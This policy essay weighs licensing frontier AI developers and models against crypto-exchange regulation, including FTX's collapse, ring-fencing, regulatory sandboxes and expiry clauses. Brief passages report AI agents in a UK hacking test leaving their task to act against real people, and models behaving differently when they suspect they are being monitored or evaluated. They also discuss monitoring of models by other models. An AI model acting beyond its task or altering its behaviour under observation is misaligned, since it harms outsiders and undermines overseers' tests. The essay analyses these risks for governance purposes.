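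They fear that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private, and that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models. The framework appears to cover only closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release. Some observers think this helps companies that publish their weights, because they can catch up with less interference. Others think it hurts them, because their models can't earn the approval that customers may start to ask for. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model.

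Nobody has yet shown that a small developer lost a customer this way, and much of the account rests on unnamed sources. The complaint about process is stronger, because Lucentblock could at least read its score and the reasons for it, whereas a small AI developer can't find out what standard it would have to meet.

### Whether licensing entrenches incumbents

The general argument behind these complaints has four premises:

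1. A licence costs a small developer about as much as a large one.
2. That cost keeps out firms that would otherwise have competed.
3. Official approval attracts customers, so products without it lose out even when they are lawful.
4. Licence holders influence the rules and gain by keeping them demanding.

If all four hold, the largest companies end up with fewer rivals, whether or not the licence makes anyone safer.

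The claim that licensing costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies is largely right. If an evaluation and its paperwork cost a hypothetical $20 million, that is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. A month's wait also hurts a company with one product more than a company with several.

The usual reply is that a threshold can exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, exempts developers that have spent less than $1 billion on AI from its main duties. For a firm at that threshold, $20 million is at most 2% of what it has spent. But the exemption weakens safety, because a company that had spent $900 million would escape those duties even if its model were as dangerous as a larger developer's. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, provided it was public, which the one in the American review is not.

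It is less clear that the cost of a licence would keep serious competitors out. Anyone building a frontier model already needs billions of dollars for computing power, and a licence would add little to that. Market size matters more. Large exchanges withdrew from Hong Kong over compliance costs when turnover there was low. An AI developer might likewise skip a small country with a demanding licence, but it probably would not skip the United States.

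Thresholds don't solve the approval problem and may make it worse, since an exempt model is also an unapproved one. The reluctance of banks and hospitals to use unapproved models would make a licence enforceable, but it would also reduce exempt developers' sales. The authority could limit those losses by publishing which models fall below the threshold and why, and by letting their developers volunteer for the same tests.

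The evidence on large developers' influence over licensing rules is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive proposed a licensing agency in 2023 but objected when the government held back OpenAI's own model in 2026, so large developers do not always want stricter control. But they have better access to the people who write the rules, as the August meeting showed. They might lobby for a lower computing threshold that covers their smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act would guard against this because it has no provision for officials to lower its threshold.

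Combining an exemption with a cap on the number of licences would defeat the exemption's purpose. A developer could grow under the threshold for years, as Lucentblock grew in the sandbox, and then need a licence when larger companies already held them all.

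## What a licence examines, and what protects users when it misses

Capital rules and caps on numbers determine who can get into a market. The authority also has to decide what its examiners will look at, and it has three main choices:

- **The firm.** Examiners check the owners, managers, money and internal controls. An approved firm can usually change its products without asking each time. Most countries license banks largely in this way.
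- **A product.** Examiners test one product in the form customers will get, as drug regulators do. If the maker changes it, they may have to test it again.
- **An activity.** The licence names a service, such as exchanging tokens for money. Any firm that offers the service needs permission, and the permission covers nothing else.

Most licences mix these. Vietnam's licence names four activities, but its dossier is mainly about the firm. Whatever the mixture, examiners will sometimes approve a firm they should have refused, and its customers then depend on rules that limit the damage. In finance, the most important of these rules is ring-fencing, which keeps customers' assets legally and physically separate from the firm's own.

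### FTX and its regulators

FTX was one of the world's largest crypto exchanges. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. According to a report that Huang and Pettigrove summarise, the group made no real distinction between customers' money and Alameda's. FTX collapsed in nine days. PwC's *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Provisional Liquidators* (2023) begins its account on 2 November 2022, when the news site CoinDesk published Alameda's balance sheet. Binance said on 6 November that it would sell its holding of FTX's own token, made a provisional offer for FTX on 8 November and withdrew it on 9 November. Most of the group filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 11 November.

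Regulators in at least seven jurisdictions had by then given some part of the group a permission. Five of them show how differently customers could fare:

| FTX company | What it had permission to do | When customers could get their assets |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Digital Markets, Bahamas | Exchange tokens for money or for other tokens | First payments in February 2025 |
| FTX Exchange FZE, Dubai | Prepare to open | It had no customers |
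| FTX Japan | Run a crypto exchange | From 21 February 2023 |
| FTX EU, Cyprus | Offer derivatives as an investment firm | From spring 2023, over a long period |
| LedgerX, United States | Run a derivatives exchange and clearing house | The firm kept operating |

FTX's Bahamian company mattered most because it served the main international platform, FTX.com. The Bahamas registers crypto firms by activity and supervises them by risk, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *DARE Bill 2023 Consultation Document* (2023). The Commission's *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2022) listed only the two exchange services for FTX, but the company also held customers' cash for the platform, according to PwC's *FTX Digital Markets Ltd. (In Official Liquidation)*. Huang and Pettigrove estimate that at least $5.4 billion in deposits passed through its accounts to another FTX company.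 The Block's *FTX Digital Markets commingled client funds, Bahamian liquidators say* reports that the liquidators found about $219.5 million in the bank and could not tell how much of it belonged to customers, who may have numbered more than 2.4 million.

The Commission suspended the company on 10 November and asked a court to appoint a liquidator. Two days later it sought an order to move the tokens into wallets it alone controlled. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022) calls this the first action anywhere against an FTX company.

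Customers then waited 27 months. According to the liquidators' account in *Twenty-Eighth Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge* (Cambridge, 2025), the company's assets were "hopelessly commingled" with those of the bankrupt group, so the liquidators agreed to pool the two. Customers with claims under $50,000 received about 120% of their claims, including 9% simple interest a year. Those with larger claims had received about 78% by December 2025. The liquidators could not yet pay about 2,200 other customers with accepted claims, because they live in countries that may restrict crypto payments.

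The 120% overstates what customers recovered, because it is a percentage of what the tokens were worth in November 2022. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $17,000 and received about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost about $95,000. The money also came from pooled assets that the two sets of administrators had recovered and sold, so the repayment does not show that Bahamian rules protected anyone. The Bahamas replaced its law with the *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2024* (2024), which has separate sections on exchanges' systems and controls and on exchanges that hold customers' tokens.

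Dubai's regulator, VARA, approved FTX in July 2022 and described its programme as open to "select, responsible international players" like FTX, according to Crowdfund Insider's *FTX Exchange FZE Obtains Dubai's First Virtual Asset Service Provider MVP License*. VARA had misjudged the group, but FTX's local company was still in the preparatory stage of licensing when the group collapsed. It had not opened the bank account for client money that VARA required before it could take customers, so it had no client exposure, according to VARA's *FTX Exchange FZE* (2022). Dubai residents may still have lost money on the international platform, and VARA asked the other firms in its programme to report how many UAE residents the collapse had affected.

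**Japan.** FTX Japan had to keep customers' assets separate and 95% of their tokens in cold storage, according to CoinGeek's *FTX Japan resumes withdrawals, shows regulations can protect investors*. Japan had tightened these rules after the Coincheck theft. Customers could withdraw both cash and tokens from 21 February 2023 through Liquid, an exchange FTX had bought the year before, according to FTX Japan (2023). FTX Japan was the first FTX company to resume withdrawals, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* (2023). Bloomberg also reports that it had about 10 billion yen ($74 million) in net assets shortly before FTX's collapse. The Japanese exchange bitFlyer later agreed to buy FTX Japan from the bankrupt group, according to Davis Polk's *bitFlyer section 363 purchase of FTX Japan*.

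The Cypriot regulator suspended FTX EU on 11 November over suspected breaches of the rules on the suitability of managers and on safeguarding client assets, according to MFSA's *Suspension of Authorisation of FTX EU Ltd*. The firm could not take new clients or do business with existing ones, except to return their money and securities on request (Consob, *FTX EU LTD (ex K-DNA FINANCIAL SERVICES LTD): suspension of authorisation*, 2022). When the firm announced that it would start returning clients' separately held funds, the regulator's chair spoke of "months of uncertainty and concern for investors" (FX News Group, *CySEC responds to FTX announcement regarding return of funds*). Backpack, a smaller exchange, later bought the company and took over repaying its clients (Digital Money Box, *CySEC Says Former FTX EU Now Trek Labs Meets Compliance, Lifts Suspension*).

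In the United States, LedgerX had been registered since 2017 with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, when FTX bought it in 2021. CFTC chairman Behnam told the Senate in *Why Congress Needs to Act* (2022) that LedgerX had to keep customers' property separate, hold enough capital for up to a year of running costs, have an independent accountant audit its token balances every year, and wall itself off from the rest of FTX. Markets Media's *CFTC Has Feet on the Ground at LedgerX* reports that it also had to undergo monthly, quarterly and annual examinations. LedgerX did not go bankrupt, and FTX reported that LedgerX held more cash than all the bankrupt companies combined.

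Behnam called this "regulation working". He was asking Congress for wider powers at the time, so he had a reason to stress the success, but FTX's own figures support him. One drawback of the wall was that the CFTC had no right to examine any other FTX company. A senator asked whether CFTC rules would have prevented the collapse if FTX itself had been a registered exchange. Tiber Creek Group's *Senate Ag FTX Collapse Hearing* (2022) records that Behnam said no, not under the agency's existing powers. He thought the agency could have prevented it if it had been able to see each day where customers' money was.

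None of the five regulators found the fraud in time. Customers of FTX Japan and LedgerX still kept their assets because these were held in separate accounts, and Dubai's regulator had no failed accounts to deal with because of a ban on taking customers. The strongest lesson of the comparison is that these safeguards worked even though the regulators had missed the fraud.

The FTX comparison cannot show how much ring-fencing helps in general, because there are only five cases and the businesses differed. FTX bought the Japanese, Cypriot and American companies when they were already operating, with their own books and systems, but set up the Bahamian one itself as a hub. The purchased companies may have kept customers' money separate partly because FTX had not yet merged them into the group. A group that is short of cash also has the most reason to take money from whichever of its companies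 holds the most.

### What could do the job of ring-fencing for AI

Ring-fencing works because an exchange knows in advance whose money it could lose and can put that money somewhere safe. An AI model may harm strangers who have never used it, and nobody can set aside their assets beforehand. In August 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. The Institute paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by October, after restricting the agents' internet access and beginning to monitor tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

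An authority therefore needs other protections that still work when its examiners approve the wrong developer or model. Four are available, and each guards against different harms.

Securing a model's weights is the nearest physical equivalent to Japan's cold storage rule. A developer can store a model offline if it has been retired or refused a licence, but not while it is in service, because the chips that answer customers need the weights in memory. For a model in use, the developer can limit who has access to the weights and how fast data can leave its buildings. If the only exit carries one megabyte a second, a thief needs almost six days to copy a 500-gigabyte model, which gives the developer time to notice. These limits protect against thieves, but not against paying customers or the developer itself.

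Monitoring can catch harms that nobody thought to test for, because it looks at what the model does. Developers now commonly use one language model to read another's actions and reasoning and block anything dangerous. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A licence that relied on monitoring would need to require regular proof that the monitoring still worked, much as LedgerX had to prove its balances.

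The power to withdraw a model limits how long a harm can continue, though only while the developer controls every copy.

Insurance and liability pay out after harm has occurred and, unlike a ring-fenced account, can compensate outsiders as well as customers. FTX's Bahamian customers waited more than two years to be paid, even though the administrators eventually recovered enough to pay many of them in full. To avoid such delays, a licence could require a fund that pays out before the courts decide who was at fault. Compensation protects people least against the worst harms, because money cannot repair them.

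All four are weaker than a separate bank account in one respect. LedgerX kept customers' cash and tokens with outside custodians, so a dishonest manager would have had to get past another company to take them. An AI developer normally guards its own weights, runs its own monitor and operates its own off switch. An authority could, for instance, have a second organisation keep the monitoring logs or give an inspector the power to order a shutdown. Both measures would give more people access to sensitive systems and customers' conversations.

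### Why a model is harder to examine than a balance sheet

An auditor can verify a company's bank balance by asking the bank. FTX's fraud depended on nobody making this routine check across the whole group. But an examiner has no outside record against which to check a developer's claim that its model is safe.

Examiners have to test the model instead, and tests only sample its behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. An evaluator who runs 10,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, the model will give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The number may be higher, because people who want a dangerous answer will look for the wording that produces it.

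New tools can make an unchanged model more capable after approval, and so can more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that models trained to reason step by step usually do better on many tasks when they have more thinking time. If a developer tested a model with a minute of thinking time per question and then sold it with an hour, the examiners would not have seen how it performs with that much time. A licence for a model would therefore have to state the maximum thinking time it covers, as well as the tools and the version.

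Finally, the model may recognise the test. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that recent models often consider whether they are under evaluation and sometimes behave differently when monitored. In a similar case, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during laboratory tests, and researchers found out by measuring the cars on the road. The equivalent for AI is to check behaviour in real use after release, so a licence that rests only on tests before release leaves out some of the best evidence.

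Outside reviewers also see less than an auditor would. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, working only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

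### Licensing the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. They think frontier AI is more like banking than drug making, because people keep finding new ways to attack a widely used model and its developer keeps changing it. A failure in a bank's processes can likewise make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later.

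Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They prefer this to a threshold based on the model for several reasons:

- Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini of 2024 was far smaller than the leading models of its day but did better than many of them in mathematics and coding. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes a related point, that growth in training runs gave regulators scarce resources to track and a rough forecast of new abilities.
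- The compute is hard to count. A law would have to say whether to include failed training runs, or the work of generating artificial training data.
- A trigger based on dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them.
- Some dangers don't belong to any one model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the safety systems. A developer might also own a capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model that knows a lot, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

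Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. It would also report major decisions that might add a lot of risk, whether it called them a release, an update or a new way of training, so the rules would not have to define a "new model". The approach leaves open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

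One objection is that a developer could evade licensing by dividing its spending among several companies. Proponents reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating linked companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that evasion would be obvious. FTX is a reason for more caution, because more than 130 companies in its group went into bankruptcy and the CFTC could examine only the one it had registered. A developer's licence should therefore give examiners the right to inspect the whole group, including companies abroad.

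Like the FRONTIER Act's exemption, a trigger based on spending would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to this. They would keep special rules for the largest developers and spend heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack. Developers in other countries are another gap. Koonin (2026) argues that compliance is much harder to verify for AI development than it was for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

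A well-run company can also release a bad model, and a company licence alone would give an authority no point at which to stop the release. Company and model licences are more compatible than the debate over them suggests. An authority that kept one file on each developer and another on each model to speed up its reviews could treat the files as the two licences. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds already combine a model trigger (training compute) with a company trigger (company size).

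### Taking a model out of service

A regulator that suspends an exchange can move its clients to another exchange. Vietnam's rules require this within 45 days. The move works because a bitcoin is the same on every exchange. Two AI models give different answers to the same request, so a hospital that has tested its software with one model must test it again if it switches to another. Customers of the two Anthropic models that went offline in June 2026 had no notice and no time to retest.

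The speed of a withdrawal should depend on the reason. If a model is helping people build weapons or its developer has lost control of it, the authority should have the model switched off at once. If the developer has missed an audit, customers can have months before the service ends. In many other cases the authority could order the developer to turn off particular functions, such as internet access, and leave the rest running. It could also follow the Cypriot regulator, which stopped FTX EU's business but let it return clients' money. A suspended AI developer would similarly need permission to return data, repair the fault and run tests.

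A licence could require the developer to keep an older approved model ready to take over customers' requests automatically if a newer one is suddenly withdrawn. Competitors may not have enough spare chips to serve those customers. If one developer handles 40% of all requests, the others would need two thirds more capacity to take them on, and few companies keep that many chips idle. The developer's older model can run on the chips freed by the withdrawal.

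This fallback fails if the problem is with the developer itself, such as thieves breaking into its network. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would then need standing contracts with a second developer, and the authority would need a list of which customers get scarce capacity first.

An orderly withdrawal would also need some less obvious preparation:

- **A record of every copy.** Cloud providers and partners may hold the weights too, and switching off the developer's own service would not affect those copies.
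- **A safe way to stop agents.** An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them in the old system and some in the new one.
- **Customers' data.** A customer can take away its documents and the examples it used to adapt the model. It cannot take the adapted version itself, which is still largely the withdrawn model.
- **A sealed copy for investigators.** The Bahamian regulator took FTX's tokens into its own wallets, but an authority that collected dangerous weights would itself become a target. An offline copy on the developer's premises, under an inspector's lock, may be safer.

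The developer could rehearse a suspension by sending a small share of requests to the fallback model for an hour every few months and reporting what broke. Without rehearsals, the threat of suspension becomes less credible as a model spreads. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and organisations use and that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An authority would hesitate to switch off a system like that over anything short of a catastrophe. Its developer would be much like a bank that is too big to fail, and the authority would find it very hard to take away its licence.

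## Expiry dates and what pilots teach

An authority may not dare to revoke the licence of a service that millions of people rely on, but it may find it easier to refuse to renew the licence when it expires. An expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, ends a law, permission or exemption on a set date unless it is renewed. A review clause is weaker because it only requires officials to write a report, and the rules stay in force whatever they conclude.

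Whereas an ordinary rule stays in force by default, even if it works badly, a rule with an expiry clause lapses unless renewed. Its supporters therefore have to make their case again, ideally with evidence gathered in the meantime.

Whether expiry protects the public depends on which rules expire. A sandbox relaxes the ordinary rules, so the stricter rules return when it ends. A licensing law adds a restriction, so if it lapses the activity becomes unrestricted again, and opponents only have to delay its replacement. Vietnam avoided this by letting its rules continue after the pilot's five years, though that also takes pressure off the government to decide. The EU instead put pressure on firms by limiting permissions for ledger platforms to six years.

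### What a pilot needs in order to teach anything

A renewal decision can rest on evidence only if officials design the pilot to produce it. They need to arrange four things before the first firm opens:

- A stated question that the results could answer either way. "Do licensed exchanges lose customers' tokens less often than unlicensed ones?" is such a question, while "Is crypto good for the economy?" is too vague.
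- Data from the first day. An authority that starts counting complaints in the third year cannot tell whether they have risen.
- A comparison group. If 2% of customers lose money, the figure means little until someone finds out how many similar customers lost money outside the pilot.
- Publication, including of failures. Without it, nobody outside the authority can learn from the results or check how officials have interpreted them.

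### Evaluations of financial sandboxes

Researchers have studied financial sandboxes more than other pilots. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first in 2016, and more than 95 other regulators have copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*.

The most careful study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), tracked fundraising by firms that entered the UK sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. It first compared 56 start-ups with one another, using firms that had yet to enter as a control for those already in. All 56 eventually passed the FCA's selection, so the result cannot simply reflect the FCA's preference for better firms. The study then matched 54 of the start-ups with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry and the sex of the chief executive.

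Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entry, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal, and their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from about 6% to 9%. The 15% figure is less reliable than the rise in the chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether they counted in dollars or in millions of dollars.

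The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents. Another evaluation of the UK sandbox, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found that firms outside the sandbox benefited too.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the sandbox's first two groups of firms. The FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50 firms, of which 41 had tested their products or were doing so. In the first group, 75% of the accepted firms finished testing, and about 90% of those (about two thirds of the firms accepted) were heading for a wider launch.

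The FCA treated this as a sign of success, but a sandbox that rarely stopped bad products would also have a high launch rate. Only one firm used its plan for closing a test early, and it did so because it lacked customers. The FCA did require safeguards. For example, firms testing money transfers through digital currencies had to guarantee refunds, and qualified advisers checked automated financial advice. In one test with a control group, customers using a savings product saved significantly more than comparable customers without it.

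The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covered 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, with tests lasting from two weeks to two years. The World Bank recommends a time limit, partly to keep unviable businesses from continuing indefinitely. Policymakers gave mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition, since firms left out may be at a disadvantage. Some said that open discussion between regulators and firms had led to rule changes, but regulators can have such discussions without a sandbox.

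| Evaluation | Firms' success | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cornelli and colleagues, UK | Capital raised, survival, patents | Not measured in 2020, because it was too early |
| FCA, UK | Tests finished, launches planned, investment received | Safeguards described, but no count of losses or complaints |
| World Bank, 57 countries | Access to markets, partnerships, competition | Safeguards compared |
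| Colombia's regulator | Exchanges' controls against money laundering and cyberattacks | No risk to consumers materialised, but no figures given |

Firms' success is easier to measure than harm to customers because deals leave records within months. Bad pension advice may harm people decades later, and a test with a few hundred customers will often miss a rare fault.

### Colombia's bank accounts for crypto exchanges

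Colombia came closest to asking a clear question. Its financial regulator, the Superintendencia Financiera, wanted to know how well banks and crypto exchanges could check customers' identities and trace their transactions if exchanges were allowed to hold bank accounts. The regulator announced that the pilot would not change any existing rules (Superintendencia Financiera de Colombia, 2020). Each participating exchange worked with a bank or payment company, and its customers could deposit and withdraw pesos but could not bring crypto into the banking system.

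In January 2021 the evaluators chose nine of 14 proposals for tests of at most a year (Superintendencia Financiera de Colombia, 2021). Seven partnerships operated, and the pilot ended on 13 June 2024, almost three and a half years after the selection. The regulator's closing statement, *Superfinanciera presenta balance del cierre del piloto* (Superintendencia Financiera de Colombia, 2024), reported no incident that endangered the pilot and no realised risk to consumers or participating institutions. It did not give the number of customers, transactions or complaints, or compare the results with those of exchanges outside the pilot.

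A clean record from seven partnerships is weak evidence. If each had a 5% chance of a serious failure every year, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no failure at all, even if all seven had run for the longest possible time, from the selection to the end.

The regulator hoped the results would help shape new rules. In February 2025, members of Congress filed a bill to regulate exchanges, and it passed its first debate that May, according to Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para segundo debate* (2025). Congress shelved the bill in 2026 before it passed its second debate. The industry association Colombia Fintech, which wants regulation, argues that the pilot showed the risks were manageable, according to Rodríguez Morales's *Criptomonedas en Colombia* (2026). By November 2026, Colombia was working on a digital-asset bill, according to EconoTimes' *Colombia Flags Digital-Asset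 Exposure Risks Across the Financial Sector*.

The pilot therefore had an end date, but nobody had a duty to act on its findings. When it ended, ordinary law applied again, and the exchanges had no regulator under that law. Crypto activity in Colombia still reached $29.1 billion in the year to June 2026.

### A place in the sandbox as advertising

Critics worry that customers and investors will take admission to a sandbox as official approval of a product not yet shown to be safe. Cornelli and colleagues cite a 2018 Financial Times article that called fintech sandboxes harmful to consumers and unfair to start-ups that do not get in.

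The best evidence that a place in the sandbox is more than publicity comes from the same study. The gains went mainly to young and small firms, which investors know least about, whereas publicity alone should help all kinds of firms about equally. The number of new investors in a deal also rose by about 30%. Firms whose chief executives had a legal or financial background benefited less, which suggests that the FCA's case officers gave the others real help with the rules. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that entry works as a "stamp of approval" and reduces regulatory costs. They concede that publicity might also help little-known firms most, so the test does not fully separate the explanations.

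For customers, this reply partly confirms the worry. The FCA selects firms before the test, based on genuine innovation and an expected benefit to consumers. Funding was already rising in the first quarter after entry, while the tests lasted six months, so investors were responding to admission, not to the results. Professional investors can check what admission means, but ordinary customers are less likely to. In South Korea, Lucentblock attracted far more customers in its sandbox than a safety trial would have needed.

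Regulators can limit the effect. The Colombian regulator used its closing statement to warn that crypto prices could fall to zero and that deposit insurance did not cover losses. A strict limit on customers would help more, since people often ignore warnings. For an AI model, the authority could also bar the developer from mentioning the government's tests in its marketing until the results are published.

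### Sandboxes for AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the date that law took effect as 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

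In April the European Commission had still not adopted the detailed rules for running the sandboxes, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). *AI regulatory sandboxes* also warned that national authorities would have unequal resources and that developers might choose the least strict sandbox, much as French regulators accused crypto firms of doing. Spain started early, and in December 2025 its AI agency published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on its first experience (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

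The Act does well on collecting evidence but poorly on publishing it. The authority writes an exit report on each project, and under the Commission's draft rules it must also publish an annual report on the sandbox, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. But an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, according to the text on compliance firm Prighter's site.

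Companies will agree more readily to publish good reports than bad ones. Suppose half of 100 exit reports are bad. If 80% of companies with a good report agree to publish it but only 20% of those with a bad one do, the public would see 40 good reports and 10 bad ones and conclude that 80% of projects went well. Publishing every report by default, with trade secrets removed, would avoid this.

These sandboxes are meant mainly for applications, such as software that ranks job candidates. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* describes the closest equivalent for frontier developers, a sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may now run itself but does not have to. It would mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

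### Utah, Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. It can agree to relax state rules for a company for up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length, while it studies the product. The office chose mental health as its first subject and made its first agreement with ElizaChat, which offers teenagers a chatbot for emotional support. In March 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health information. Because the law came so soon after the agreement, it probably drew more on the office's talks with clinicians and companies than on any trial results, which is consistent with what policymakers told the World Bank.

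A later agreement is better designed. In January 2026 Utah let the health company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor deciding each one. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, so the state could compare the AI's decision with a doctor's on the same request. If the doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the state could be 95% confident that the serious error rate was below about 1.2%. That still allows up to about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals, so the state would need to keep checking a sample after the doctors stepped back.

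Utah also shows how easily an expiry date can move. The legislature set its 2024 AI law to expire in May 2025, then extended it to July 2027 before there was much evidence to judge it by. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 allows longer trials, of up to 36 months.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers from federal rules that hinder them. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. Applicants would have to explain the risks and how they would limit them, and Congress would get annual reports on the programme. Like other pending bills, the bill lapses if it has not passed when this Congress ends.

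Supporters of the bill can point out that many federal rules predate modern AI and that a two-year limit gives agencies regular chances to end a bad waiver. But renewal could become routine. After eight years a company will have customers and investors who depend on the waiver, and officials may find it as hard to refuse renewal as to revoke a licence. Renewal would work better if the company had to produce new evidence each time, including a comparison with firms that followed the ordinary rule. The bill would also have little effect on the release of frontier models, because few federal rules apply to it and companies would therefore rarely need a waiver.

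### Whether a five-year pilot can keep up with AI

OpenAI took ten and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. At that pace a five-year pilot would span almost six such steps, and a finding about what the first models could do would be out of date by the end. The sponsors of Colombia's bill made a similar point about crypto, arguing that a law covering every use of the technology could take many years to write and would be obsolete by the time it was finished, so Congress should start with the main issues and add others later.

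Some findings would last longer because they concern people and procedures. Over five years, an authority could learn whether developers report incidents honestly, how long a competent review takes, and how often two teams of evaluators reach the same verdict on the same model. Most importantly, it could learn whether pre-release tests predict what goes wrong afterwards.

Rapid replacement even helps with that last question, because every release is another trial. If an authority reviewed 12 models a year, it would have 60 cases after five years, whereas a pilot with five exchanges would have only five firms. Before each release, the evaluators could record the probability that users would defeat a particular safeguard within three months. If they gave 30 models a 20% chance each, about six safeguards should fail. If 15 failed, the evaluators would have been far too optimistic, since that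 many failures would occur less than once in a thousand times if their forecasts were right.

This method is limited because models do not stay comparable. Newer models more often consider whether they are being evaluated, so tests that predicted behaviour well in the first year might predict it badly in the fifth. The authority would have to keep checking its forecasts and give more weight to recent ones. The method also cannot cover the worst disasters, which are too rare to check forecasts against.

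A comparison group is harder to find, because no responsible authority would release a dangerous model unreviewed as a test. An authority could instead compare models just above the threshold for review with those just below it. It could also randomly assign minor updates to 10-day or 30-day reviews and see whether the longer reviews catch more faults. Outsiders can learn very little from the current American arrangement, because most of it is not public.

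### A date, a new model or a threshold

The authority could tie expiry to a calendar date, the arrival of a new model, or some model reaching a set level of ability (a capability threshold).

| What triggers expiry | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Everybody can plan for it, and developers cannot influence it | A leap in ability may come long before the date |
| A new model | The permission never covers a model that nobody has examined | Developers can call a new model an update |
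| A capability threshold | The rules come up for review when the risk has changed | Someone has to measure the ability, and developers gain by not finding it |

Mythos showed that leaps in ability do happen. If a leap made the rules outdated at a random moment in a five-year term, they would have an average of two and a half years left to run, almost three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. A two-year term would cut the average to one year, but it would leave less time to gather evidence and take up more of the legislature's time.

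A permission should cover only one version of a model, so that each successor needs its own. Customers could keep using the old version until its developer retired it or the authority found a reason to withdraw it. The licensing rules should come up for review on a fixed date, or earlier if a model passes a published threshold. Independent evaluators, not the developers, would have to run the tests for that threshold.

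The law must also settle what happens if the legislature misses the date. If the duty to hold a licence lapsed, developers opposed to licensing would gain by stalling. A safer default would keep the old rules for existing models and restrict new models above the threshold to trusted partners until the legislature decided. Developers would then have a strong reason to press for a decision.

Under that default, opponents of AI could stall instead and keep useful models from the public. The authority could be allowed to release a model during the deadlock if it published its evidence and reasons, and others had the right to challenge the decision in court.
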